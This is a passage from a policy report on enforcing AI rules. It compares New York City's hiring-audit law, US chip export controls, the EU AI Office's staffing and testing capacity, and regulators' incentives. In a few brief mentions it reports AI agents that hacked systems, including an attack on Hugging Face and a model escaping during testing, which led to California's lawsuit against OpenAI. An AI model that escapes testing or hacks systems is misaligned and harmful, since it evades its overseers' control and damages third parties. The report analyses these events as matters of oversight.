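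The law also puts its duties on employers, although most of them rent their tools from software vendors. The vendor holds the training data and knows how the tool works, but often neither the employer nor its auditor can see either. The frontier laws avoid this mistake by putting the main duties on the company that trained the model.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

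DCWP had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. In September 2024, more than a year after enforcement began, a DCWP spokesperson told Columbia News Service that the city had not received any. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, with complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

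Bad call handling only partly explains why so few complaints reached DCWP. If the helpline also lost three quarters of real complaints, people made about four times as many as DCWP received, which is still very few for a city of more than eight million. The more important reason is probably that applicants don't know a tool rejected them. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service that "job-seekers are none the wiser".

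DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible breaches. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody has proved these breaches, and one company may account for more than one of them. Even so, the gap is too wide to be explained only by the Comptroller's staff being stricter.

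All 32 companies that DCWP checked came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. DCWP had therefore checked the companies most likely to be complying, and its review could not have found an employer that had not published one.

DCWP had limited technical skill of its own but had an arrangement for help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that DCWP did not consistently use this help. DLA Piper adds that staff did not use their formal workbook for such investigations. Checking 32 published documents against a list of legal requirements takes weeks of work at most. DCWP's failure to use the help and the workbook looks more like low priority than incapacity.

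### What the city changed

DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its limited resources justified waiting for complaints. The point about resources is fair, but the one about evidence is weak, because an agency that rarely looks for violations is unlikely to find many. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more use of the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools where needed.

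DCWP agreed to handle complaints better, but it declined to investigate why they were so rare or to set up a process for finding breaches without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the possible breaches the Comptroller had found, though it might look at some. This left the larger problem, that few victims can complain, mostly unaddressed.

*Null Compliance* had blamed the law for this, saying that it gave DCWP no powers to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. The Comptroller's reading seems the better one, since DCWP had already reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would profit from stricter enforcement, but their account of the figures agrees with the others.)

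The larger changes came after Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP in early 2026 under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. The city plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). In September Levine announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial budget of $4 million, to help build cases. According to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026), DCWP and two other city agencies also issued a policy statement on AI enforcement that autumn. In October DCWP proposed a rule that companies cannot escape liability under consumer law by blaming their technology.

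Levine's DCWP is willing to act against large companies. In September DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million over alleged violations of the city's rules for delivery workers. The settlement also requires DoorDash to set up a system that lets workers send trip data directly to DCWP's analysts, so the city will no longer depend on workers knowing which law their employer has broken. A similar requirement for hiring tools would solve much of the complaints problem.

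It is unconfirmed whether DCWP has fined any employer under Local Law 144, before or after these changes. The Comptroller found that enforcement actions were rare and poorly documented, with no follow-up to check that companies had fixed the problem. Law firms have been predicting stricter enforcement since January 2026, but this is weak evidence because such predictions also bring the firms clients. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

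Illinois and Connecticut have written their laws differently. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, so a discriminatory result is itself a violation. Connecticut's law, which applies from October 2027, covers any tool whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision. This closes part of New York's loophole. But Connecticut requires no audits and relies on notices to applicants and employees, the people New York found least able to enforce its law.

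### How a chip's speed became a legal limit

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, administers export controls. In October 2022 it began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and it normally refused applications. It also restricted exports of the machines that make such chips. The aim was to slow China's development of advanced AI, particularly for military use.

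BIS defined the restricted chips with a measure now called total processing performance:

total processing performance = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Nvidia's A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which was 4% over the limit of 4,800. Multiplying by bit length makes the score hard to manipulate, because using shorter numbers doesn't lower it. With 8-bit numbers the A100 works twice as fast, at 624 trillion operations per second, but its score is still 624 × 8 = 4,992.

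Under the 2022 rule, BIS restricted a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together, so a fast connection matters. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connection slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of the much faster H100 with a similarly slowed connection.

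| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Total processing performance | Connection speed (GB per second) | Position for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Restricted from 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, then by licence |

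The H800 had more than three times the processing performance the rule was supposed to limit, and Nvidia sold it legally. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers used more efficient software to work around the chip's slower connection.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the condition about connections, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. It also restricted some weaker chips according to their performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip below 4,800 now needed a licence if it scored at least 2,400 with a density of 1.6 or more, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 or more. Without this addition, a company could have split a powerful chip into several small ones that each scored below 4,800.

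Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, just under 2,400, and has a density of about 2.9, just under 3.2. The H20 is far slower than an H100 for training, but it reads data from its memory faster, at about 4.0 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. When a trained model writes an answer, the chip often spends more time reading data from memory than calculating, so the H20 was good at running models. BIS had limited the kind of computation that mattered most when it wrote the rule. Legislators who count only training computation have the same problem.

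In April 2025 BIS stopped exports of the H20 by writing to Nvidia that this chip, and others with similar memory or connection speeds, now needed a licence. Such a letter is much quicker to issue than a new formula, and harder to design around because the company cannot know in advance exactly what the agency will object to.

### Checking where the chips went

Besides the legal workarounds, some buyers obtain restricted chips illegally through other countries. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the export limits rest on the assumption that officials can verify who uses a chip after its sale, notice when someone diverts it through a third country, and prevent a restricted buyer from renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips. The limits themselves don't give officials any of these abilities.

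The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had to enforce the chip export limits with a small staff. In the 2024 fiscal year it had a budget of about $191 million and roughly 600 employees, who oversaw exports of all sensitive products, not only chips. About a dozen export control officers worked abroad, visiting foreign buyers to check that the goods were where they should be. One officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, including several of the main suspected transit countries. The administration asked Congress for $303 million for 2026, an increase of more than half.

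Nobody knows how many chips evaded the export limits. Grunewald and Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all H100s working together at 40% utilisation, they could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about three weeks, but in reality the chips were of several types and had many owners. The highest estimate is more than ten times the lowest, and BIS cannot tell whether its enforcement is improving if it does not know how many chips it is missing.

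Prosecutors have won some cases. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. A Houston company and its owner had already pleaded guilty. The number of chip cases that have ended in convictions since then is unconfirmed.

The penalties are severe by the standards of AI law. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. A reseller that makes a $5 million profit on a $10 million shipment risks a $20 million fine. Under Becker's formula, that fine deters the reseller if the chance of paying it exceeds 25%. BIS has collected large fines from established companies, including the disk maker Seagate, which agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to the Chinese firm Huawei.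 But a small trading company can close before BIS acts against it, and then the maximum fine makes little difference.

### Selling what the rule restricted

The American government also changed its mind about which chips companies could sell to China. In July 2025, three months after BIS stopped sales of the H20 there, Nvidia said officials had assured it of licences to resume them. In August the company agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales.

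President Trump went further in December, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times as much as the H20 and more than three times the original limit. The announcement came on the same day as the Justice Department's smuggling case, which involved H200s and other chips.

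BIS put the change into a rule in January 2026. It would consider licences case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 and stayed under a limit on memory speed, instead of normally refusing them. The rule at least covered memory, which the earlier thresholds had missed. The number of H200s Nvidia has delivered to Chinese customers since then is unconfirmed.

Supporters of selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China say that Chinese companies will otherwise buy from Huawei and help it catch up with Nvidia, and that American companies need the revenue for research. Opponents answer that China cannot yet make enough good chips of its own, so each American chip sold gives it more computing power to train AI models. Whichever side is right, more inspectors would not have kept the H200 out of China once the President had decided to allow the sales.

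### How far the two cases resemble frontier AI

The table sorts the main failures by where they came from.

| Source of the failure | Hiring audits | Chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Employers judge whether the law covers them; no result is too bad to publish | Chip makers could sell products just below the line; the controls include no way to track chips after sale |
| Staff and procedure | Reviewers missed most of the possible breaches and did not use the help they had | Too few officers to check buyers in the main transit countries |
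| Policy | The city waited for complaints and declined to look for breaches without them | The government allowed sales of chips that it had earlier restricted |

Frontier AI should be easier to supervise than hiring in one respect, because only a few firms build frontier systems. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that the law can therefore deal with these firms without a massive increase in state capacity. About ten companies received the AI Office's safety letters, whereas New York has thousands of employers and the population of chip resellers keeps changing. A frontier developer cannot close down and reopen under another name to avoid a fine. It would also find it harder to claim that a law does not apply, since a compute threshold leaves less room for interpretation than the weight a recruiter gives to a score.

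The AI Office's short list of companies makes them easier to find, but that does not help much if nobody examines their documents closely. New York's DCWP had only 32 companies to review, and the evidence was on public websites, yet its reviewers missed most of what the Comptroller's staff found. A frontier safety report is much harder to judge than a bias audit.

SB 53 resembles the hiring law more than the AI Act does. Under both, a company publishes documents about itself, no agency has to approve them, and enforcement depends heavily on outsiders noticing something wrong. Both also raise the question of whether a company's own reading of a condition exempts it from a duty, which was the central issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. In California, watchdog groups and a hacked company have at least raised the alarm, whereas a rejected job applicant has no such help.

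AI Audits USA found that three firms produced more than half of the published hiring audits, even though thousands of employers were potential clients. Illinois and others who plan to require outside evaluations of frontier developers may end up with even fewer auditing firms, because there are only a few such developers.

The chip case better shows what happens to a numerical threshold. BIS could easily find out what Nvidia sold, because the company announced its products openly. Having only a handful of large chip makers to supervise did not prevent workarounds, because the workarounds were legal. BIS took about 11 months to close the A800 gap and more than a year to restrict the H20. Several generations of AI models would come out in that time, so the Commission would do better to designate a model that stays just under 10^25 FLOP than to wait for a new threshold. This power works much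 like the letter BIS used to restrict the H20.

Chip smuggling is the weakest comparison, because a chip fits in a suitcase and can change hands several times, while a frontier training run fills a data centre for weeks and ends in a product that the developer usually wants to advertise. An undeclared model used only inside the company would be more like smuggling, because the developer would want to hide it from the regulator.

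The reversals over the H20 and H200 could not happen in quite the same way under the EU's AI Act. The Act gives the Commission no power to sell exemptions from the safety duties, and the Commission would have to amend the compute threshold publicly. But it can leave a breach unpunished without changing the law, and outsiders would find that much harder to notice than an announcement by the US President.

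## Staff, money and technical skill

A common explanation for weak enforcement is that regulators have too few people who understand AI. This is easiest to check at the EU's AI Office, which has published the most about its staff.

### How many people the AI Office has

The AI Office has grown every year, but more slowly than planned. The table combines figures from Voss's *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (2025), Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A dash marks an unconfirmed figure.

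| Date | Whole AI Office | Staff working on the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 |
| May 2025 | About 100 | – |
| September 2025 | More than 125 | – |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 in the safety unit alone |
| Late July 2026 | – | 71 in the safety and compliance units |

In September 2025 the AI Office wanted to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought its staff to about 160. Nine months later Commissioner Virkkunen said it had "more than 140".

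Only about half of these people enforce the AI Act. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. The compliance and safety units do most of the enforcement, while the remaining four do other work, such as supporting robotics research or the use of AI in health care. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July, slightly fewer than Virkkunen had reported in June. Some staff may have left in between, or the two counts may include different people.

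The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) announces about 40 more jobs in the two units during 2027, for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The jobs depend on the next budget, and the Commission can postpone or stop the recruitment. A first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to six years in total.

Some of this growth may not benefit the supervision of frontier models. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people. When the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, it estimated that the AI Office's new tasks would need 53 full-time posts. It could fill 15 of these by moving existing staff, which also leaves 38. The new tasks include supervising chatbots and other products whose maker also built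 the underlying model, and AI features inside very large online platforms. The match suggests that the Commission wants many of the new people for this extra work, though it could be a coincidence.

Critics had asked for many more staff. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, wanted over 200 people in the two units by the end of 2025. The organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. If the Commission fills all 40 jobs and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people in 2027, little more than half of Voss's figure two years after his deadline. Pour Demain's target looks more achievable, though some of the 111 will work on other parts of the Act.

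### Why hiring is slow

The AI Office competes for staff with the companies it supervises. Its 2025 job advertisements listed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, according to Transformer, and EU staff pay very little tax. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn over $1 million a year. Michael McNamara, another member of the European Parliament, said the EU's salaries would be considered good in almost any other sector. But the Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little room to offer an outstanding candidate more.

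Low pay makes it harder, but not impossible, to hire specialists. The safety unit's early recruits included Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford University and the think tank RAND, and others from Google and UK AISI.

The procedure is also slow. Candidates for the 2027 jobs had to apply by 8 September 2026 and register separately in an EU database. When a post opens, the European Commission searches the applications and may invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both, but it doesn't have to hire them. A good engineer with another offer is unlikely to wait. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while their applications were in progress.

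Applicants must also be EU citizens. This excludes most British experts, although London and Cambridge are among Europe's main centres for AI. Transformer describes citizenship as a requirement for all Commission staff, but according to Kroet, EU rules allow exceptions where a department needs them. The Commission has reason to be careful with them. In 2023 it chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as a chief economist, and she withdrew after President Macron and others objected to her nationality. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, says there is also an unwritten political preference for a mix of nationalities, which shrinks the pool further.

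None of this fully explains why the AI Office took so long to fill its most important scientific post, that of lead scientific adviser, who guides the testing of general-purpose models. Dozens of people had applied by the deadline in December 2024, but the post was still vacant in September 2025, as was that of head of the safety unit. By August 2026 the European Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, as adviser. It is unconfirmed whether the safety unit now has a permanent head. The AI Office had a year to prepare its tests between the start of the duties and the start of its powers, and the adviser's post was vacant for at least part of that year.

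### What other governments have

UK AISI has hired much faster than the EU's AI Office. Voss put UK AISI at over 150 people in December 2024, and by August 2025 it had around 250, about 90 of them technical. The AI Office added about 40 people over a similar period. UK AISI started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations that Transformer cites.

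UK AISI can pay more than most of the civil service, hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and avoid much of the usual bureaucracy. Because it has all three advantages, its growth doesn't show which matters most. Pay probably doesn't fully explain that growth, since even a generous government salary is far below what the top AI companies offer.

The 2026 staff and budgets of UK AISI and CAISI are unconfirmed. Hiring more people would not give either institute any power over developers.

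California Attorney General Bonta is building in-house expertise through a programme on AI oversight and accountability, according to Mediafax. The number of people in the programme is unconfirmed.

A small staff at the state's Office of Emergency Services could keep up with reading AI reports. If ten large developers each filed a summary of their internal risk assessments every three months, the office would receive 40 summaries a year, and one specialist spending a day on each would need about two months. Checking whether the summaries are accurate would take far longer.

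New York's new office also has no confirmed headcount or budget. It can reasonably start small, because only a few companies are large enough for the law to cover. But it will need at least one person who can tell when a technical claim in a safety framework makes no sense.

### How many models a small team can test

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much testing the AI Office could do itself. Suppose it has 20 technical staff who can evaluate models, which is plausible because Virkkunen said that most of the roughly 40 people in the safety unit have technical backgrounds. Suppose they spend 60% of their time on evaluations and the rest on the other tasks in the Commission's job notice, such as investigating breaches, following the market and talking to developers. Suppose also that a thorough evaluation takes 18 person-months, for example six people for three months. This figure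 is a guess, and the real one could vary a lot between models.

20 people × 12 months × 0.6 = 144 person-months a year

144 ÷ 18 = 8 evaluations a year

Eight evaluations would not cover every frontier release. The total for 2026 is unconfirmed, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone released at least eight models or versions: GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 Cyber, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, and Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Fable from Anthropic. Some of these are closely related, so a tester could reuse part of the work, but the list leaves out Google, Meta, xAI and all the Chinese developers.

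The AI Office could still provide a serious check on what developers say about their models without testing every release. About ten companies received the safety letters of August 2026, so eight evaluations a year would be enough to test one model from each of them every 15 months.

Speed is a bigger problem than the total. Under these assumptions, the equivalent of 12 people work on evaluations at any time. If they split into four teams of three, each evaluation takes six months. Two teams of six would take three months per evaluation, but could run only two at once. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 within about three months, so even the larger teams might finish a report on a model just as its successor came out.

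By early December 2026, the AI Office had held its powers for only four months. A small team that began work in August might still be testing, so the lack of a published result is no sign of unwillingness. The lack of any known evaluation in progress is weak evidence of unwillingness, because the AI Office could have started one without announcing it.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

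| Change | Evaluations a year |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Staff spend only 30% of their time on evaluations | 4 |
| The AI Office hires ten more technical staff | 12 |
| Another institute supplies the tests, which cuts the work to 6 person-months | 24 |
| Outside experts do the testing, and staff spend 3 person-months supervising each evaluation | 48 |

Hiring ten more technical staff would fill a quarter of the 40 planned jobs and add only four evaluations a year. The Commission has not said how many of those jobs will go to technology specialists. To reach 24 evaluations a year by hiring alone, the AI Office would need 60 technical staff instead of 20. It could gain much more by reducing the work each evaluation requires.

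### Ways to add capacity

The Commission could pay its specialists more. Doubling the pay of 20 people from $120,000 to $240,000 would cost $2.4 million a year, which is not much for supervising an industry this rich. The main obstacle is that EU pay scales apply to everyone, so an exception for AI engineers would cause resentment among other staff and probably require a change in the rules. The higher salary would still be far below what a leading AI company pays, so it might help more with keeping people who already want to work in government than with attracting people who don't.

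Longer contracts would help too, and would cost less. A specialist who moves to Brussels on a one-year contract takes a considerable risk, and will start looking for another job within months if an extension is uncertain. The six-year limit will also force the AI Office to let some people go when they have the most experience.

National governments and universities could lend staff to the AI Office for a year or two. Such secondments avoid much of the recruitment procedure, and the original employer can often keep paying the salary. But each person leaves just after learning the job. AI companies could lend people with more recent experience of frontier models, though they would have a conflict of interest.

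Contractors look most promising in the table, because the law already lets the Commission appoint outside experts. The figure of 48 evaluations holds only if enough qualified and independent experts exist, which is doubtful. The AI Office also needs its own staff who can write the assignment and tell a careful evaluation from a superficial one. Without them, it would have to trust the contractor much as it now has to trust the developer.

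The 60 members of the scientific panel can advise on difficult questions, but they can't replace employees. If each gave ten working days a year, the panel would provide 600 days, about as much as three full-time staff.

Another option is to charge the industry. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU collects an annual supervisory fee from very large online platforms, up to 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income. The AI Act has no equivalent fee for model developers. Copying the existing formula would be a mistake, because a company that makes a loss would pay nothing, however large its revenue. A fee of 0.01% of revenue would work better. A company with $65 billion in revenue would pay $6.5 million a year, enough for 54 salaries at the top of the 2025 range. But fees would not speed up hiring unless the Commission also changed its procedure.

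Governments could also share the testing. According to Christoph, the EU, the United States, the UK, Japan and South Korea belong to a network that is developing common methods for evaluating advanced AI. Sharing makes sense because building a test can take longer than running it. UK AISI spent five months on its simulated company network, and the AI Office would gain little by building another one like it.

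Sharing a test is easier than sharing its results. A developer that voluntarily gave UK AISI access to a model might object if the findings reached a regulator that could fine it, and might offer less access next time. The institute might also worry that an EU case would reveal its test to the accused company. The safest arrangement is probably for the AI Office to borrow the test environment, write its own tasks and run them with its own access to the model.

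### Which tasks need specialists

A shortage of specialists can explain why the AI Office has not tested a model, but many enforcement steps don't require testing. The table sorts the main tasks by the skills they need.

| Task | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Noticing that a company has not published its training-data summary | Anyone with a list of companies |
| Sending a second request with a deadline, or opening proceedings | Lawyers |
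| Checking an estimate of training computation | One specialist, within days if the records are good |
| Comparing a safety framework with what the company did | A lawyer with a specialist to consult |
| Judging whether a developer's security is adequate | Several security specialists |
| Finding out what a model can do without its safeguards | A technical team, for months |

The AI Office has done some of the easy work quickly. Mätzler notes that it sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers began, and it didn't need the 2027 recruits to do so.

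The letters on training data are the best test of whether a lack of technical capacity is the real obstacle to enforcement, because checking whether a company has published the required summary doesn't take an engineer. If the company still hasn't published it after a formal request, the AI Office could move towards a decision without examining the model.

No formal proceedings over these summaries were publicly known by early December. This was not yet strong evidence of reluctance, since only three months had passed. Some companies may have published a summary since then, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But if a company with a newer model has published nothing by the summer of 2027 and still faces no proceedings, a lack of AI experts will be a weak explanation for the inaction.

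A shortage of lawyers might be a better explanation. If the safety unit had 36 of the 71 enforcement staff in July 2026, only 35 were left for compliance, and they also have to handle the new tasks from the amendments. The European Commission's *Legal Officer in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* (2026) advertised a post for another lawyer in this unit, with a deadline two weeks after enforcement began. Lawyers who know EU competition or product safety law are much easier to find in Brussels than people who can test a frontier model, so the Commission could fix this shortage fairly quickly if it wanted to.

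California has gone further than the AI Office with less access. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face, although his office has no power under SB 53 to test a model. His investigators used subpoenas and public documents. He will probably need technical experts to win at trial, but he can hire them for that one case. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI Office, because its power to fine began only after the attack and the law it enforces may not cover an escape during testing. Still, the California case shows that a regulator can start a case about a frontier model without first building a testing laboratory.

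EU governments have also been slow with tasks that require no technical skill. They had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce other parts of the AI Act, along with a single contact point in each country. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), the Commission's list had only eight of the 27 contact points in March 2026. These authorities don't supervise general-purpose models, and some countries may have had to pass a law first. But AI researchers' salaries are very unlikely to explain a seven-month delay in naming a contact point.

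The replies to the August safety letters fall between these extremes, because specialists have to read them but there are only about ten. If two people spent two weeks on each reply, that would take 40 person-weeks. The 12 full-time equivalents in the earlier calculation could finish in less than a month, even with some delay while they waited for the companies to clarify their answers. It would then be mainly up to lawyers and their superiors to decide what to do about an unsatisfactory reply.

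## Agency incentives and political pressure

Officials deciding how to respond to an unsatisfactory answer also have to consider their own agency's interests. A case can raise the agency's standing or embarrass it, and politicians control its budget. These concerns exist even if no company tries to influence the agency, and they can lead a regulator with enough staff to do very little. Governments can also apply pressure, as the US government did in 2026 when it openly pushed the EU to go easier on American technology companies.

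### What officials stand to gain or lose

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the US Food and Drug Administration owed much of its power over drug companies to its reputation for expertise and for protecting patients. An agency that depends on its reputation considers how judges, politicians, scientists and companies will see each decision. The AI Office is new and has little established reputation, so an early blunder would do it serious harm. Carpenter's theory predicts that it will choose a first case it is almost sure to get right. The theory also predicts that agencies will respond firmly to open defiance. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), Attorney General Bonta's complaint accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing his investigations, which gave him a reason to sue beyond the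 hack.

Kent Weaver observed in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. The same applies to regulators. If the AI Office delays a safe model, the developer complains at once, but if it ignores a dangerous one, probably nothing happens for a long time. After an accident, however, people blame the regulator for having done nothing. Regulators who want to avoid blame should therefore do little before an accident and a lot after it, and prefer to let outside experts make the risky judgements.

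Fear of losing in court has a similar effect. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled Commission fines of €1.06 billion on Intel and €997 million on Qualcomm, after years of work on both cases. Suppose an agency opens a case only if

p × W > (1 − p) × L

where p is the chance of winning, W is what the agency gains from a win, and L is what it loses from a defeat. If a defeat hurts three times as much as a win helps, the agency needs a chance of winning above 75%. It would drop a case with a 60% chance, even though the public might benefit from a ruling either way, since a defeat at least shows legislators what the law fails to cover.

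Politicians who set a regulator's budget can influence it without mentioning any case. In 1980, after the US Federal Trade Commission tried to restrict television advertising to children, Congress limited its powers over such advertising and let its funding lapse, which briefly closed the agency. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran found in a 1983 study that the agency's choice of cases followed the views of the members of Congress who oversaw it. The AI Office may face some of this pressure now, because the 38 extra posts the European Commission has proposed for it still depend on the EU's 2027 budget, as Soares notes.

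Agencies also prefer work they can count. James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) describes how managers who cannot observe results concentrate on the activities they can observe. A regulator can count letters and closed files, but not the disasters that a safety investigation prevented. A team that could finish either 12 cases about missing documents or one about a disputed risk assessment in a year will look much more productive in its annual report if it chooses the cases about missing documents.

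| Incentive | Predicted behaviour towards a threshold | Record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | A safe first case; firmness when a company defies the agency publicly | California sued OpenAI after complaining of thin answers |
| Blame avoidance | Action after a visible accident; reliance on outside experts | The EU asked specific questions about incidents after the July break-ins |
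| Fear of losing in court | Cases about models far above the threshold; few designations below it | No designation below 10^25 FLOP is publicly known |
| Budget | Caution while politicians are deciding on money | No EU proceedings known while the 2027 posts are pending |
| Countable work | Missing paperwork before contested risk judgements | About 20 EU letters on copyright and about ten on safety, sent together |

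The record fits these predictions fairly well, but most of it would also fit an AI Office that was short of staff or had chosen to start with dialogue. The last row is the most useful because the prediction is only half right. The AI Office asked about safety from the start rather than dealing with the missing summaries first. But it has not yet had to make a contested judgement, and asking a question is much less risky than deciding that a company's answer is inadequate.

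The Commission has also taken one legal risk, at least in words. An unnamed official said the AI Act can cover a model that escapes from a test, a broad reading that could lead to the first court battles with developers, according to Punto Informatico. An agency that mainly feared losing in court would have kept quiet, but the remark does not commit the Commission to bring a case.

Voters elect California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, so his incentives differ from those of an appointed official in Brussels. A lawsuit against a famous company brings attention even if the state loses years later. Bonta's office announced its lawsuit under the title *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The case isn't necessarily weak, but how fast regulators act depends partly on who can reward them, which can make an elected prosecutor too eager and an appointed official too cautious.

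### Promoting and policing the same industry

The AI Office has to both supervise AI and encourage its use in Europe. Its two enforcement units answer to the same commissioner as the units that promote AI. Commissioner Virkkunen has said that the AI Act gives "innovators legal certainty while protecting the public interest", according to Help Net Security. Supervision often helps adoption, since companies are more willing to buy AI products they trust. The two aims conflict when a safety order would delay a model that European firms want, or would hurt a European developer that the Commission hopes will compete with American ones.

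The best-known attempt to separate regulating an industry from promoting it comes from nuclear power. A US law of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting private nuclear power and protecting the public from its dangers. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the agency's experts testified that they doubted its standards for emergency cooling systems, and critics accused its leaders of playing down such doubts. Congress abolished the agency in 1974, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to a separate body that later became part of the Department of Energy.

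The new commission took over most of the old agency's safety staff and rules, and the split did not immediately produce a tough regulator. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator. Supervision then became stricter, probably more because of the accident than the reorganisation. Later critics complained of the opposite problem, saying that a regulator with no responsibility for energy supply had every reason to refuse or delay new reactors. In 2024 Congress told the commission to rewrite its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power.

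Separating the AI Office's enforcement units from the rest of the office would therefore be sensible but would not do much by itself. The units would get their own leadership and a budget that nobody could quietly move to promoting AI. But they would lose easy contact with scarce technical colleagues, and the same officials would bring their habits to the new body.

California's conflict of interest is about money. An August 2026 report cited by the Los Angeles Times put AI-related venture capital in the state that year at $366 billion, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to budget projections, this funding helped to turn a deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. (The newspaper describes the sum both as about 90% of all American venture capital and as three times what the other states attracted. Those can't both be right, since 90% would be nine times as much.)

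The US Minerals Management Service is a closer parallel than nuclear power. It collected royalties from offshore oil companies and policed the safety of their rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the government gave the two tasks to separate offices. California already has some separation of this kind, since the Attorney General does not collect taxes and voters elect him separately from the governor. Bonta sued one of the two companies that contributed most to the surplus, so the state's dependence on them did not stop him. That dependence may have more influence on the governor and legislators, who have to balance the budget and who decide how strict the law is.

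### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Politicians can also change the rules a regulator enforces. The EU did so in July 2026 with the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify its digital laws. Help Net Security reports that the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products are delayed by one year, until August 2028.

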